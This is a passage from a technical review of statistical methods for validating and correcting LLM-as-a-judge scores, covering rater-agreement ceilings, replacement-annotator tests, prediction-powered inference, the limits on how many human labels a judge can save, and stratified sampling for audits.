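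Simple features of the text barely predict which cases physicians will dispute. Borgohain and Mariathas predicted disputes from the length of the reply, the wording of the criterion and a few similar measures, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.58. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so 0.5 is chance. Numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance, at 0.485. Disputes were most common on replies of middling quality (AUC 0.689), but this is partly circular because the researchers measured quality with the same labels that define a dispute.

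### Testing the ceiling claim

Suppose each item has two possible verdicts, one of them right, and each rater independently picks the right one with probability *p*. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A perfect judge always gives the right verdict, so it agrees with a single rater whenever that rater is right, which has probability *p*.

| Chance that a rater is right | Two raters agree | Perfect judge agrees with one rater | Perfect judge agrees with the majority of five |
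|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 99% |

The perfect judge always agrees with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, because only one side of the comparison makes mistakes. A judge that is right with probability *q* agrees with a rater with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which exceeds the raters' agreement with each other, *a*, only if *q* is greater than *p*. A judge that is exactly as accurate as one typical rater therefore scores *a*.

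One small study produced figures close to the 70% row. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding unusual research ideas. An automated pipeline turned the ideas into experiments and research reports, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. To check this judge, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and each compared one pair of reports, with five people per pair. The experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 68% of the time. The judge also matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs.

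Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. The model supports that interpretation, since a judge that agrees with raters 68% of the time, when each rater is right 70% of the time, would be right 95% of the time. But ten pairs are far too few to rely on that conclusion. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. That 58% is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from five people flipping coins, so there may have been very little expert consensus for the judge to follow.

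The percentages published in the same study fit only two patterns of votes, in which the majority side holds either 36 or 38 of the 50 votes. A judge could therefore have matched at most 36 or 38 votes (72% or 76%), and this one matched 34 (68%).

### A range for GDPval

For GDPval, where experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, solving the equation for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.82

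A perfect grader would then agree with a single expert about 82% of the time. GDPval's automated grader agreed 66% of the time, which is 16 points below that limit and five points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other. Under the same model, the grader would be right on about 74% of comparisons and an expert on 82%.

This calculation depends on several assumptions. One is that there are only two possible verdicts, which GDPval's data violate because the experts could also declare ties. Another is that each comparison has a right answer, which may not be true when two good deliverables have different strengths.

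The 82% limit also assumes that all comparisons are equally difficult. If experts instead always agreed on 42% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, they would still agree 71% of the time overall (42% plus half of 58%). But a judge could do no better than a coin flip on the disputed comparisons, so its limit would equal the experts' agreement rate of 71%. With two possible verdicts and independent raters, any mixture of easy and hard comparisons gives a limit between 71% and 82%.

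Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench mainly to a cap set by the physicians' disagreement. But GPT-4.1 only matched a typical physician. By the same reasoning, the limit on GPT-4.1's plain agreement with one physician is between 78% and 87%, and its exact value cannot be determined from HealthBench's labels. Finding it would take at least four physicians per case, because with two or three, the expected pattern of votes depends only on the average disagreement.

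Independence is the most doubtful assumption for long reports. Two hurried readers may both prefer the worse report because it looks better. Their agreement makes *p* look too high, and a judge that also favors good presentation scores better than one that finds the errors. Agreement rates cannot reveal this shared mistake, which is another reason to test raters on reports with known faults.

### Testing a judge as a replacement rater

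If human agreement is the score of a typical rater, developers can ask whether the judge is at least as good as one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items or so, and works as follows:

1. Set one person aside. On each item, compare how closely that person and the judge each match the remaining people.
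2. Count the items on which the judge matched them better and those on which the person did.
3. Test whether the person's lead, as a share of all items, is smaller than an allowed margin.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set a larger margin when human work costs more, using 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. With 100 items and a margin of 0.2, it could pass even if each expert matched the other experts better than the judge did on 20 items, and the judge matched them better on 15. That may be acceptable for a benchmark average, but it is hard to justify where a single wrong verdict has serious consequences, which is often why someone hired experts.

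Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible judge under this test predicts the majority vote, or the mean when the labels are scores. A judge therefore does best on the test by matching the group, whether or not the group is right.

They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets of mostly short items such as restaurant reviews, news summaries and images of skin lesions. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. Results often differed between qualities of the same text. For news summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency with the article.

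The test requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens with long reports because each person has time for only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance and can handle several raters. By default, replacing a label may increase disagreement (1 − α) by at most 10%, so if human α is 0.6, it can fall no lower than 0.56. AltRA-Test repeats the draw on many random resamples of the items, and the judge passes if the increase stays within this limit in at least 95% of them.

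With the default prompting method, 18 newer models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The share rose to 47% when each model used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human labels had an α of 0.90. Replacing one of the three human labels with the best model's label lowered α to 0.61. These datasets contain short texts, images, audio and video, so the pass rates are weak evidence about judges of long reports.

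Omar and colleagues could check the test against correct answers on one set of images. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average human, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree at all. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human α fell below 0.1, and the researchers advise against using the test when α is below 0.2.

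About 100 items were often sufficient, but each needs three human labels. At the pace of the ScholarQA-CS2 experts, labelling 100 reports three times would take 75 to 83 hours. A developer might do that once for an important benchmark, but probably not for every new version of the judge.

*Judge's Verdict* uses a simpler comparison for short answers that raters check against a reference. Three people labelled all 1,994 items, with an average kappa of 0.801 between them. The researchers calculated each judge's average kappa with the three people, then measured how many standard deviations it was from the human average. They called the 23 judges within one standard deviation "human-like" and the four more than one standard deviation above the average "super-consistent".

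Three annotators produce only three pairwise kappas, so both the human average and the standard deviation are uncertain. The published scores seem to use a human average near 0.78, since a judge with a kappa of 0.798 counts as above average. The categories are also hard to interpret. Super-consistent judges might be oversimplifying complex judgements, as the researchers warn, but a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the annotators should also have a higher kappa with them than they have with each other.

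### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All these tests allow each rater only one verdict per item, even if the rater thinks two are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. The paper compares the usual method, which it calls forced choice, with response sets, in which raters select every verdict they consider reasonable.

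Suppose people assess 100 reports as adequate or inadequate. Sixty are clear, and either verdict is reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose, people call the borderline reports inadequate. Judge A also calls them inadequate but gets 12 of the clear reports wrong. Judge B gets all the clear reports right but calls 30 of the borderline ones adequate.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
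| Agreement with forced choices | 88% | 70% |
| Verdicts that people consider reasonable | 88% | 100% |

A developer who collected only forced choices would pick A, although B makes no clear mistakes. Adding more raters would not fix this if they all treat borderline reports the same way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal which verdicts raters found reasonable, even if the raters make no errors.

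The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though the difference was typically smaller.

Developers can collect the missing information by letting raters answer "either verdict is reasonable". This differs from a tie, which means the two reports are equally good, because a rater may clearly prefer one report and still accept that someone with other priorities would choose the other. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced-choice ratings. That could save a lot of work on long reports, where reading takes most of the time.

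The method depends on raters honestly using the extra option to accept both verdicts. A tired rater could select it for every difficult report, and then almost any judge would look good on the reports where its mistakes are most likely. Developers could ask for a short reason whenever a rater selects it, and track how often each rater does so. They still need a rule for borderline reports if the judge's verdict decides what a customer receives.

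## Statistical theory of correcting judge scores with a few human labels

Correcting a judge's average score with a random sample of human labels can give a more precise estimate than averaging those labels alone. The gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and it is small for judges that agree with experts as often as those in the studies of whole reports.

### Control variates

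The method predates AI judges. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied it to simple metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by the words it shares with a reference text. They adapted it from control variates, a standard technique for reducing random error in simulations.

Suppose people label 100 outputs that happen to have higher metric scores than the rest. Those outputs are probably a little better than average, so the average of their human labels is probably a little too high, and the method lowers it. The method works even if the metric's scores are too high or too low overall, as long as they tend to rise and fall with the human labels.

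Chaganty and colleagues measured the gain as the number of labels needed without the metric, divided by the number needed with it for the same precision:

gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average opinion of many raters, and γ is the variance due to disagreement among raters divided by the variance in quality between outputs. A gain of 2 means that half the labels are enough.

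They tested this on short answers to questions and on news summaries of two or three sentences. The gains ranged from a factor of 1.08 to 1.15, which saves 7% to 13% of the labels. The gains were small partly because the metrics were weak. On one system's answers, for example, the correlation between ROUGE and the human verdicts was only 0.31.

The other reason was that the raters' scores were noisy. For overall summary quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could only have doubled the value of each label. Chaganty and colleagues reduced γ to 0.36 by having raters correct each summary instead of scoring it, but this raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. By their formula, the lower noise would reduce the number of labels needed by about a third, which is too little to offset the higher price.

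The same limit applies to modern judges. Disagreement between physicians accounts for a little over 60% of the variance in HealthBench's labels. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average verdict of all physicians on every reply could therefore make each label only about 1.6 times as valuable.

### The estimate and its best weight

Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to any kind of machine prediction. In its original form, it subtracts the judge's whole average error, which can be less precise than ignoring the judge, because that error is itself an estimate from a small sample. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

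estimate = *h* + λ(*g_N* − *g_n*)

The average human label on the *n* labelled outputs is *h*. The judge's average score is *g_n* on those same outputs and *g_N* on *N* further unlabelled outputs. The corrected estimate is *h* + λ(*g_N* − *g_n*). Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The judge's bias is the same in *g_N* and *g_n*, so it cancels out for any fixed λ.

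The variance of the estimate, which is its squared standard error, is

σ_h²/*n* + λ²σ_g²(1/*n* + 1/*N*) − 2λσ_hg/*n*

where σ_h² is the variance of the human labels, σ_g² is the variance of the judge's verdicts, and σ_hg is their covariance, which measures how strongly the two move together. The first term is the variance from human labels alone. The second is the noise that the judge adds, and the third is the noise that it removes. The variance is lowest when

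λ = σ_hg / [(1 + *n*/*N*)σ_g²]

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the same result in terms of a judge's error rates on pass/fail verdicts.

### The 100 reports again

In the earlier example, experts passed 90 of 100 reports, and the judge passed 94, including 87 that the experts also passed. Suppose the judge also grades 2,000 more reports from the same system and passes 93% of them.

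The variance of a pass/fail label is the pass rate times the fail rate. This gives σ_h² = 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and σ_g² = 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564. The covariance is the share of reports that both the human and the judge passed, minus the share expected by chance, or 0.87 − 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.024. The best weight is 0.024 / (1.05 × 0.0564), or about 0.4.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of human labels |
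|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only (λ = 0) | 90% | 3.0 | 100 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 89% | 3.2 | 89 |
| Best weight (λ ≈ 0.4) | 89.6% | 2.8 | 112 |

A judge with 90% agreement can save very little human labelling. Full correction makes the estimate worse than using the human labels alone, because the judge's errors on the 100 labelled reports vary more than the human labels do. With the best weight, 2,000 judge verdicts improve the estimate as much as 12 extra human labels would, and an unlimited number of verdicts would be equivalent to only 13.

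Even the gain of 12 labels is uncertain, because it depends on the judge having caught three bad reports. The gain would have been about 5 labels if the judge had caught two, and about 22 if it had caught four.

### What an agreement rate is worth

With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, the gain is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and single human labels. This is the same limit as in the 2018 formula, because disagreement among raters already lowers the correlation with a single label. In the example, ρ is 0.34.

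Ninety per cent agreement is much more useful when good and bad outputs are equally common. If experts pass 50 of 100 reports, and the judge wrongly passes five and wrongly fails five, the correlation ρ is 0.8 and the limit is 2.8. Whenever experts pass half the outputs and the judge makes equal numbers of errors in each direction, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one.

| Agreement on balanced pairs | Largest possible gain | Labels saved |
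|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 | 4% |
| 66% | 1.11 | 10% |
| 71% | 1.21 | 18% |
| 75% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 85% | 1.96 | 49% |
| 90% | 2.78 | 64% |
| 95% | 5.26 | 81% |

The rates of 66% and 71% roughly match those of GDPval's grader and the best judging method on *DeepResearch Bench*. The benchmarks' data were not perfectly balanced, so the savings are approximate, but they suggest judges of whole outputs would save at most a fifth of the labels.

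Judges of single criteria look much better by this measure. The MKA judge's kappa of 0.91 implies a correlation of about 0.91 and a limit near 6. But an expert who checks one criterion in a deliverable still has to open and understand the file, so saving five labels out of six would save less than five sixths of the work. If the developer wants an average over deliverables, *n* has to be the number of deliverables, and ρ the correlation between the human and judge scores for whole deliverables.

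### Why a judge may never save half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass/fail verdicts, no unbiased estimate can save more human labels than the one with the best λ, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample. They showed that this estimate already reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

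They also identified a common situation in which the gain cannot exceed 2, however many verdicts the judge provides. It arises when the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the pass rate of the system under evaluation. The judge's errors are then at least as frequent as the system's bad outputs. Dorner and colleagues expect this with new models that may be better at a task than the judge is.

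The limit follows from looking only at the outputs the judge fails. Let *f* be the true share of bad outputs and *g* the share that the judge fails. Let *P* be the share of the judge's fails that are correct, and *R* the share of bad outputs that it catches. The squared correlation can then be written as

ρ² = [(*P* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)] × [(*R* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)]

The judge can err by passing bad outputs or failing good ones. If it makes at least as many errors as there are bad outputs, it must fail at least as many good outputs as bad ones. At most half of its fails are therefore correct, so *P* is at most 0.5. For a judge that does better than chance, the first factor is at most *P* and the second is at most *R*, so their product is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2. The requirement of at least 50% agreement excludes judges whose verdicts are strongly opposed to the human ones.

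The example meets the condition exactly because the judge makes ten errors and there are ten bad reports. The gain is much smaller than 2 because the judge catches only three of the bad reports. The gain would approach the limit of 2 only if bad reports were rare and the judge caught nearly all of them while failing an equal number of good ones.

The same argument works with "pass" and "fail" swapped, so the limit also applies to a difficult benchmark where the judge makes more errors than there are good outputs. A judge that avoids this condition can still produce only a small gain. On balanced pairs, a judge with 66% agreement makes fewer errors than there are outputs of either kind, but its gain is only 1.11.

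Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on the short answers of MT-Bench. The gain stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often far below 2, especially on MMLU. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a firm verdict raised the gain, but it remained below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

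The models in these tests are now several generations old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used. A stronger judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more if it makes fewer errors than the system it judges. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many errors as the system has failures, the limit on this reduction rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. Such a judge is plausible when checking is easier than doing, for example when it has an expert's answer. This accuracy is harder to achieve for research reports, where finding an omission may require nearly as much knowledge as writing the report.

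### How many labels to collect

Developers can also use the variance formula before a study to decide how many human labels they need. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) does this with a doubly robust estimator, a method from research on missing data. The estimator predicts the missing human ratings from the judge's ratings, then corrects the predictions with the available human ratings.

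A doubly robust estimate is valid if either the model that predicts the missing ratings or the model that describes which ratings are missing is right. In an evaluation, the researchers choose which outputs people rate, so they know the second model exactly. A bad judge can therefore make the estimate less precise but not biased. For a simple average, the doubly robust estimate is as precise as prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

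Suppose a study would need *n*₀ labels without a judge, and the judge grades *T* outputs in total, including those that people label. The number of human labels needed is then

*n* = *n*₀(1 − ρ²) / (1 − *n*₀ρ²/*T*)

In Kim's example, *n*₀ is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge verdicts, 65 human labels are enough. With only 400 verdicts, 93 are needed. The number of labels needed cannot fall below *n*₀(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, so most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand verdicts. For the judge in the 100-report example, ρ² is 0.11, so about 90 of the 100 labels would still be needed.

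The researchers have to estimate ρ² in a pilot study, and if their estimate is too high, the result will be less precise than planned. If the true value in Kim's example were 0.40 instead of 0.70, the 65 labels and 2,000 verdicts would be as precise as 106 human labels alone, about half the number planned.

Kim also considers two groups of outputs that the judge grades with different accuracy. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be their shares of all outputs, *p*₁ and *p*₂ the shares that people label in each, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ the judge's correlations. If the human ratings vary equally in both groups, the study reaches its target when

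1/*n*₀ = (1/*T*) × [1 + *w*₁(1 − ρ₁²)(1/*p*₁ − 1) + *w*₂(1 − ρ₂²)(1/*p*₂ − 1)]

Many combinations of *p*₁ and *p*₂ satisfy this equation. The one that needs the fewest labels makes each share proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so people label a larger share of the outputs in groups where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. With two groups of 500 outputs, squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, and a target of 200, this combination uses 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second.

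Kim compares these 94 labels with the 195 needed by a design that puts most of its labels in the group where the judge is already good. But labelling the same share of both groups would take about 101, so the better allocation saves only 7%. In Kim's own comparisons with equal shares, the saving is up to 12.9% when the squared correlations are 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

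Comparing two systems takes many more labels than estimating one score. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the required numbers from the same variances. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labels per system, with separate samples, is about

7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the human labels for the two systems. Detecting an improvement from a 90% to a 95% pass rate takes about 430 labels per system. At the pace of the ScholarQA-CS2 experts, that is nearly 230 hours of reading. A judge like the one in the example would lower it to about 380 labels per system and 200 hours, if it were equally useful on both.

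### Small samples and poor judges

These formulas assume that the variances and the best λ are known, but in practice researchers estimate them from the same few labels, which can make the judge look more useful than it is. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that one natural way of calculating the variance, which treats the estimated λ as fixed in advance, always gives a smaller variance than using human labels alone, so even a judge that gave random verdicts would appear to help.

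*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package designed to prevent such errors. It moves the estimated weight towards a more stable value and includes the weight's uncertainty in the result. It also does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. This minimum is very low for systems that rarely fail. At a 90% pass rate, about one in five samples of 15 reports contains no bad reports, and the simple formula would then give a standard error of zero.

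Arawjo suggests, based on simulations, that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor when ρ² is below 0.2. The gain is at most 1.67 when ρ² is 0.4 and 1.25 when it is 0.2. The judge with 90% agreement falls below the lower threshold, as would a judge with 71% agreement on balanced pairs.

The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo simulated researchers who test for differences between systems using only the judge's scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because an accurate judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a slight bias toward one system becomes statistically significant. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false result, even though the researchers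 in the scenario had combined several judges and checked them on separate data.

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, show how little a poor judge adds in practice. They evaluated systems that search for documents and then answer a question, usually with a name or another short phrase. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, was very lenient. It accepted 88% of one system's correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones, and so marked 57% of the answers as correct when only about 30% were. (One table in the paper gives 21%, which does not fit its other figures.)

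When the researchers added 5,000 answers labelled by the AI judge to 200 labelled by humans, the 95% interval for the share of correct answers narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points. About 35 extra human labels would have narrowed it as much, close to the 40 that the formula for λ predicts from the judge's error rates.

They also measured how often the system behaved properly, which meant answering correctly when it had found the right documents and declining to answer when it had not. The interval for this share narrowed from 9.4 to 8.0 points, but the average error barely changed, from 1.74 to 1.70 points, so the narrower interval may overstate the improvement.

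When human labels are scarce, accepting some bias can make an estimate more accurate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates and the system's failure rate together, but only allow error rates that are plausible given the human labels. This restriction can bias the result slightly while making it less variable. The mean squared error, which includes both bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that treat all outputs alike. When they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, it was up to 30% lower than with the best alternative. These maximum reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels, respectively.

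### Using a correction on a new model

The correction assumes that the labelled outputs come from the same systems and tasks as the rest, and this is the assumption that fails most easily. Angelopoulos and colleagues require both sets to have the same distribution. Developers can ensure this by drawing the labelled sample at random from the outputs they want to evaluate. They violate the assumption if they let experts choose interesting cases, or if they reuse last month's labels after changing the system.

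Suppose a new version of the example system has a true pass rate of 95%, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passes 96.7% of good reports and 70% of bad ones, so it passes 95.3% of all reports. It overstated the old version's pass rate by four points. Subtracting those four points from the new score gives 91.3%, so a real improvement of five points appears to be only 1.3. The correction fails because the new version produces fewer bad reports for the judge to pass by mistake.

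The Rogan–Gladen estimator, originally a method for correcting the results of medical tests, avoids this problem by using the error rates directly:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − share of bad outputs passed) / *J*

where *J* is Youden's *J*, or 0.967 − 0.70 = 0.267 in the example. The formula gives (0.953 − 0.70) / 0.267, which is the correct 95%. But dividing by such a small number also magnifies every mistake by nearly four. If the judge disliked the new version's style and passed 94% of its good reports instead of 96.7%, the formula would give 85.5%. The new version would then look worse than the old one.

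In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same reversal in real data when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. On mathematics, the judges' *J* was fairly similar for both models. On biology, one judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models on biology produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

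In Fiedler's simulations, a correction with shared error rates could be worse than no correction. Prediction-powered inference was more stable because it used human labels from each model separately. Its main drawback is that it needs those labels. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that each new model and benchmark needs its own labels, and they examine what can be learned from a judge without any.

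If a judge's error rates are the same for every model and it does better than chance, enough pass/fail verdicts will rank the models correctly. Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more score levels, a correct ranking is not guaranteed even with unlimited data, because opposite true rankings can produce the same scores under different judge error rates. This limitation applies to the many judges of long reports that use five- or ten-point scales. In tests on five benchmarks, the rankings were robust on some, including GPQA's science questions, but not on Omni-MATH's mathematics problems.

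Checking whether the judge's error rates have changed before reusing a correction takes more labels than the correction saves. In the example, the judge caught three of ten bad reports, so its true catch rate could be between about 7% and 65%. Measuring that rate to within ten points would take about 80 bad reports, and because only one report in ten is bad, experts would have to label about 800 reports to find them. Labeling a random sample of 100 reports from the new version would give its pass rate directly, with a standard error of two or three points.

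## Sampling more heavily where the judge is likely to be wrong

Developers can correct a judge's average score more precisely if people check a larger share of the reports the judge is likely to get wrong. The result stays unbiased as long as every report has a known, nonzero chance of being selected and each checked report is weighted by the inverse of that chance. The gain is modest unless the developer can predict most of the judge's errors. Researchers have measured this gain on summaries, stories, chat answers and simulations, but not on long reports.

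### Weighting each check

Suppose a judge has graded 10,000 reports and experts have time to check about 100. The developer could give doubtful reports a 2% chance of selection and the others a 0.5% chance. Each doubtful report the experts check then stands for 50 reports, and each other report they check stands for 200. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

Let *g_i* be 1 if the judge passes report *i* and 0 if it fails it. Let *h_i* be the expert's verdict on the same report, and π_i the report's chance of selection. With *N* reports in total,

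estimated pass rate = (1/*N*) × [Σ *g_i* + Σ (*h_i* − *g_i*)/π_i]

where the first sum covers all reports and the second covers only the checked ones. If the judge wrongly passed a report with a 2% chance of selection, that report adds −50 to the second sum when an expert checks it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds 0.02 × (−50) = −1, which is exactly the correction it needs. The same is true for any chance above zero. But if a wrongly passed report has no chance of selection, no weight on the other reports can reliably make up for it.

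### How strongly to favour doubtful reports

If the developer selects each report independently, the variance of this estimate is

(1/*N*²) × Σ (*h_i* − *g_i*)² × (1/π_i − 1)

The squared difference is 1 where the judge is wrong and 0 where it is right. The developer can't know this in advance, so they replace the squared difference with *e_i*, the estimated probability that the judge is wrong about report *i*. The best plan then minimizes Σ *e_i*/π_i for a fixed expected number of checks.

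Raising π_i by a small amount lowers that sum in proportion to *e_i*/π_i². If this ratio were higher for one report than for another, the developer could improve the estimate by moving some chance of selection to the first report. At the best allocation, the ratio is therefore the same for every report, which means that

π_i is proportional to √*e_i*

If the judge is four times as likely to be wrong on one report as on another, the first report should have twice the chance of selection. For numerical scores, *e_i* becomes the expected squared difference between the judge's score and the expert's.

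Zrnic and Candès (2024) developed this kind of sampling into a general method in *Active Statistical Inference*. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) worked with groups of items instead. Kim's rule for dividing human labels between two groups follows the same logic.

### An example with two groups

Suppose the developer flags a fifth of the 10,000 reports as uncertain, perhaps because the judge expressed low confidence. The judge errs on 30% of the flagged reports and 5% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 10%. Wrong passes and wrong fails are equally common within each group.

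Each group's share of the checks should be proportional to its size times the square root of its error rate. This gives 0.2 × √0.30 = 0.110 for the flagged reports and 0.8 × √0.05 = 0.179 for the rest, so about 38 of the 100 checks should go to flagged reports.

| Checks of flagged reports | Checks of other reports | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of proportional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
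| 20 (proportional) | 80 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 38 (best) | 62 | 2.9 | 120 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.0 | 114 |
| 70 | 30 | 3.5 | 81 |
| 90 | 10 | 5.8 | 30 |

The best split lowers the variance by about 17% compared with proportional sampling, as much as 20 extra checks would. An even split is nearly as good, but concentrating too heavily on flagged reports is worse than ignoring the flags. With only ten checks of unflagged reports, each error found there adds 800 errors, or eight percentage points, to the estimate. Those ten checks also have a 60% chance of finding no errors, which would make the judge look much better than it is.

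Weighting the results matters as much as how the sample is split. Suppose experts find 11 errors among the 38 flagged reports and 3 among the other 62. The raw error rate is 14%. But each flagged report represents 2,000/38 reports and each of the others represents 8,000/62, so the weighted estimate is 579 + 387 = 966 errors in 10,000 reports, or 9.7%.

Checking only flagged reports cannot measure how good the judge is. It would find an error rate of 30%, three times the true rate, and would miss the 400 of the 1,000 errors that are in unflagged reports. It may still be a good way to find verdicts to correct, since 100 checks would turn up about 30 errors, compared with 14 or 15 under the best split.

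The developer's gain depends on how well the flags predict errors. If the flagged fifth contained 90% of the errors, the best split would be 60 to 40 and would halve the variance. If the flags didn't predict errors at all and the judge erred on 10% of both groups, the 38–62 split would raise the variance by 14%.

The best split also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For the judge's error rate, the variance within a group is *e*(1 − *e*) instead of *e*. The best split is then about 34 to 66, and the saving falls to about 12%. The same applies to the pass rate if all the judge's errors go in one direction.

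Even a good split helps little when the judge adds little information. If experts pass 90% of the reports, 100 randomly chosen human labels alone give a standard error of 3.0 points, and the best split lowers it only to 2.9.

### The LongDS-Bench audit

The judge's own verdict can also define the groups. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LongDS-Bench* when checking an AI judge of data analysis. Their benchmark has 68 tasks, in each of which an agent answers an average of about 33 requests in sequence, with later requests depending on earlier results. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decides whether each answer matches a reference answer.

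The researchers audited 450 verdicts, about half on answers the judge had marked correct and the rest on answers it had marked incorrect. The 450 included 75 verdicts from each of six subject areas and 90 from each of five models. Three people each checked 150 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Human says correct | Human says incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says correct | 207 | 22 | 229 |
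| Judge says incorrect | 9 | 212 | 221 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.86). Xu and colleagues describe the sample as 225 verdicts of each kind, but their table has 229 and 221. The exact kappa they report fits the table better. No answer had two human labels, so the audit cannot show how often the humans would have agreed with each other.

On the full benchmark, the five models' average score was about 41%, so the judge marked fewer answers correct than incorrect. The audit therefore included roughly one in 20 of its passes and one in 30 of its fails. To undo this imbalance, let *p* be the judge's pass rate. The judge was wrong on 9.6% of its passes (22 of 229) and 4.1% of its fails (9 of 221), so

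corrected pass rate = 0.904*p* + 0.041(1 − *p*)

At a pass rate of 41%, this gives 39.5%, and the judge's error rate is 6.3% instead of the 6.9% in the raw sample.

Reweighting also changes the judge's estimated error rates. In the raw sample, the judge passed 9.4% of the wrong answers and failed 4.2% of the right ones, which makes it look lenient. After reweighting, the rates are 6.5% and 6.1%. The judge looked lenient mostly because the audit oversampled answers it had passed.

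The formula works for any pass rate, as long as 9.6% of passes and 4.1% of fails are still wrong. As with a correction reused on a new model, that is unlikely if the pass rate changes because a new system gives more correct answers. A more plausible assumption is then that the judge still passes 6.5% of wrong answers and fails 6.1% of right ones, in which case the Rogan–Gladen formula applies instead. The two assumptions give very different results.

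| Judge's pass rate | Corrected rate if passes and fails stay equally reliable | Corrected rate if errors on right and wrong answers stay equally common |
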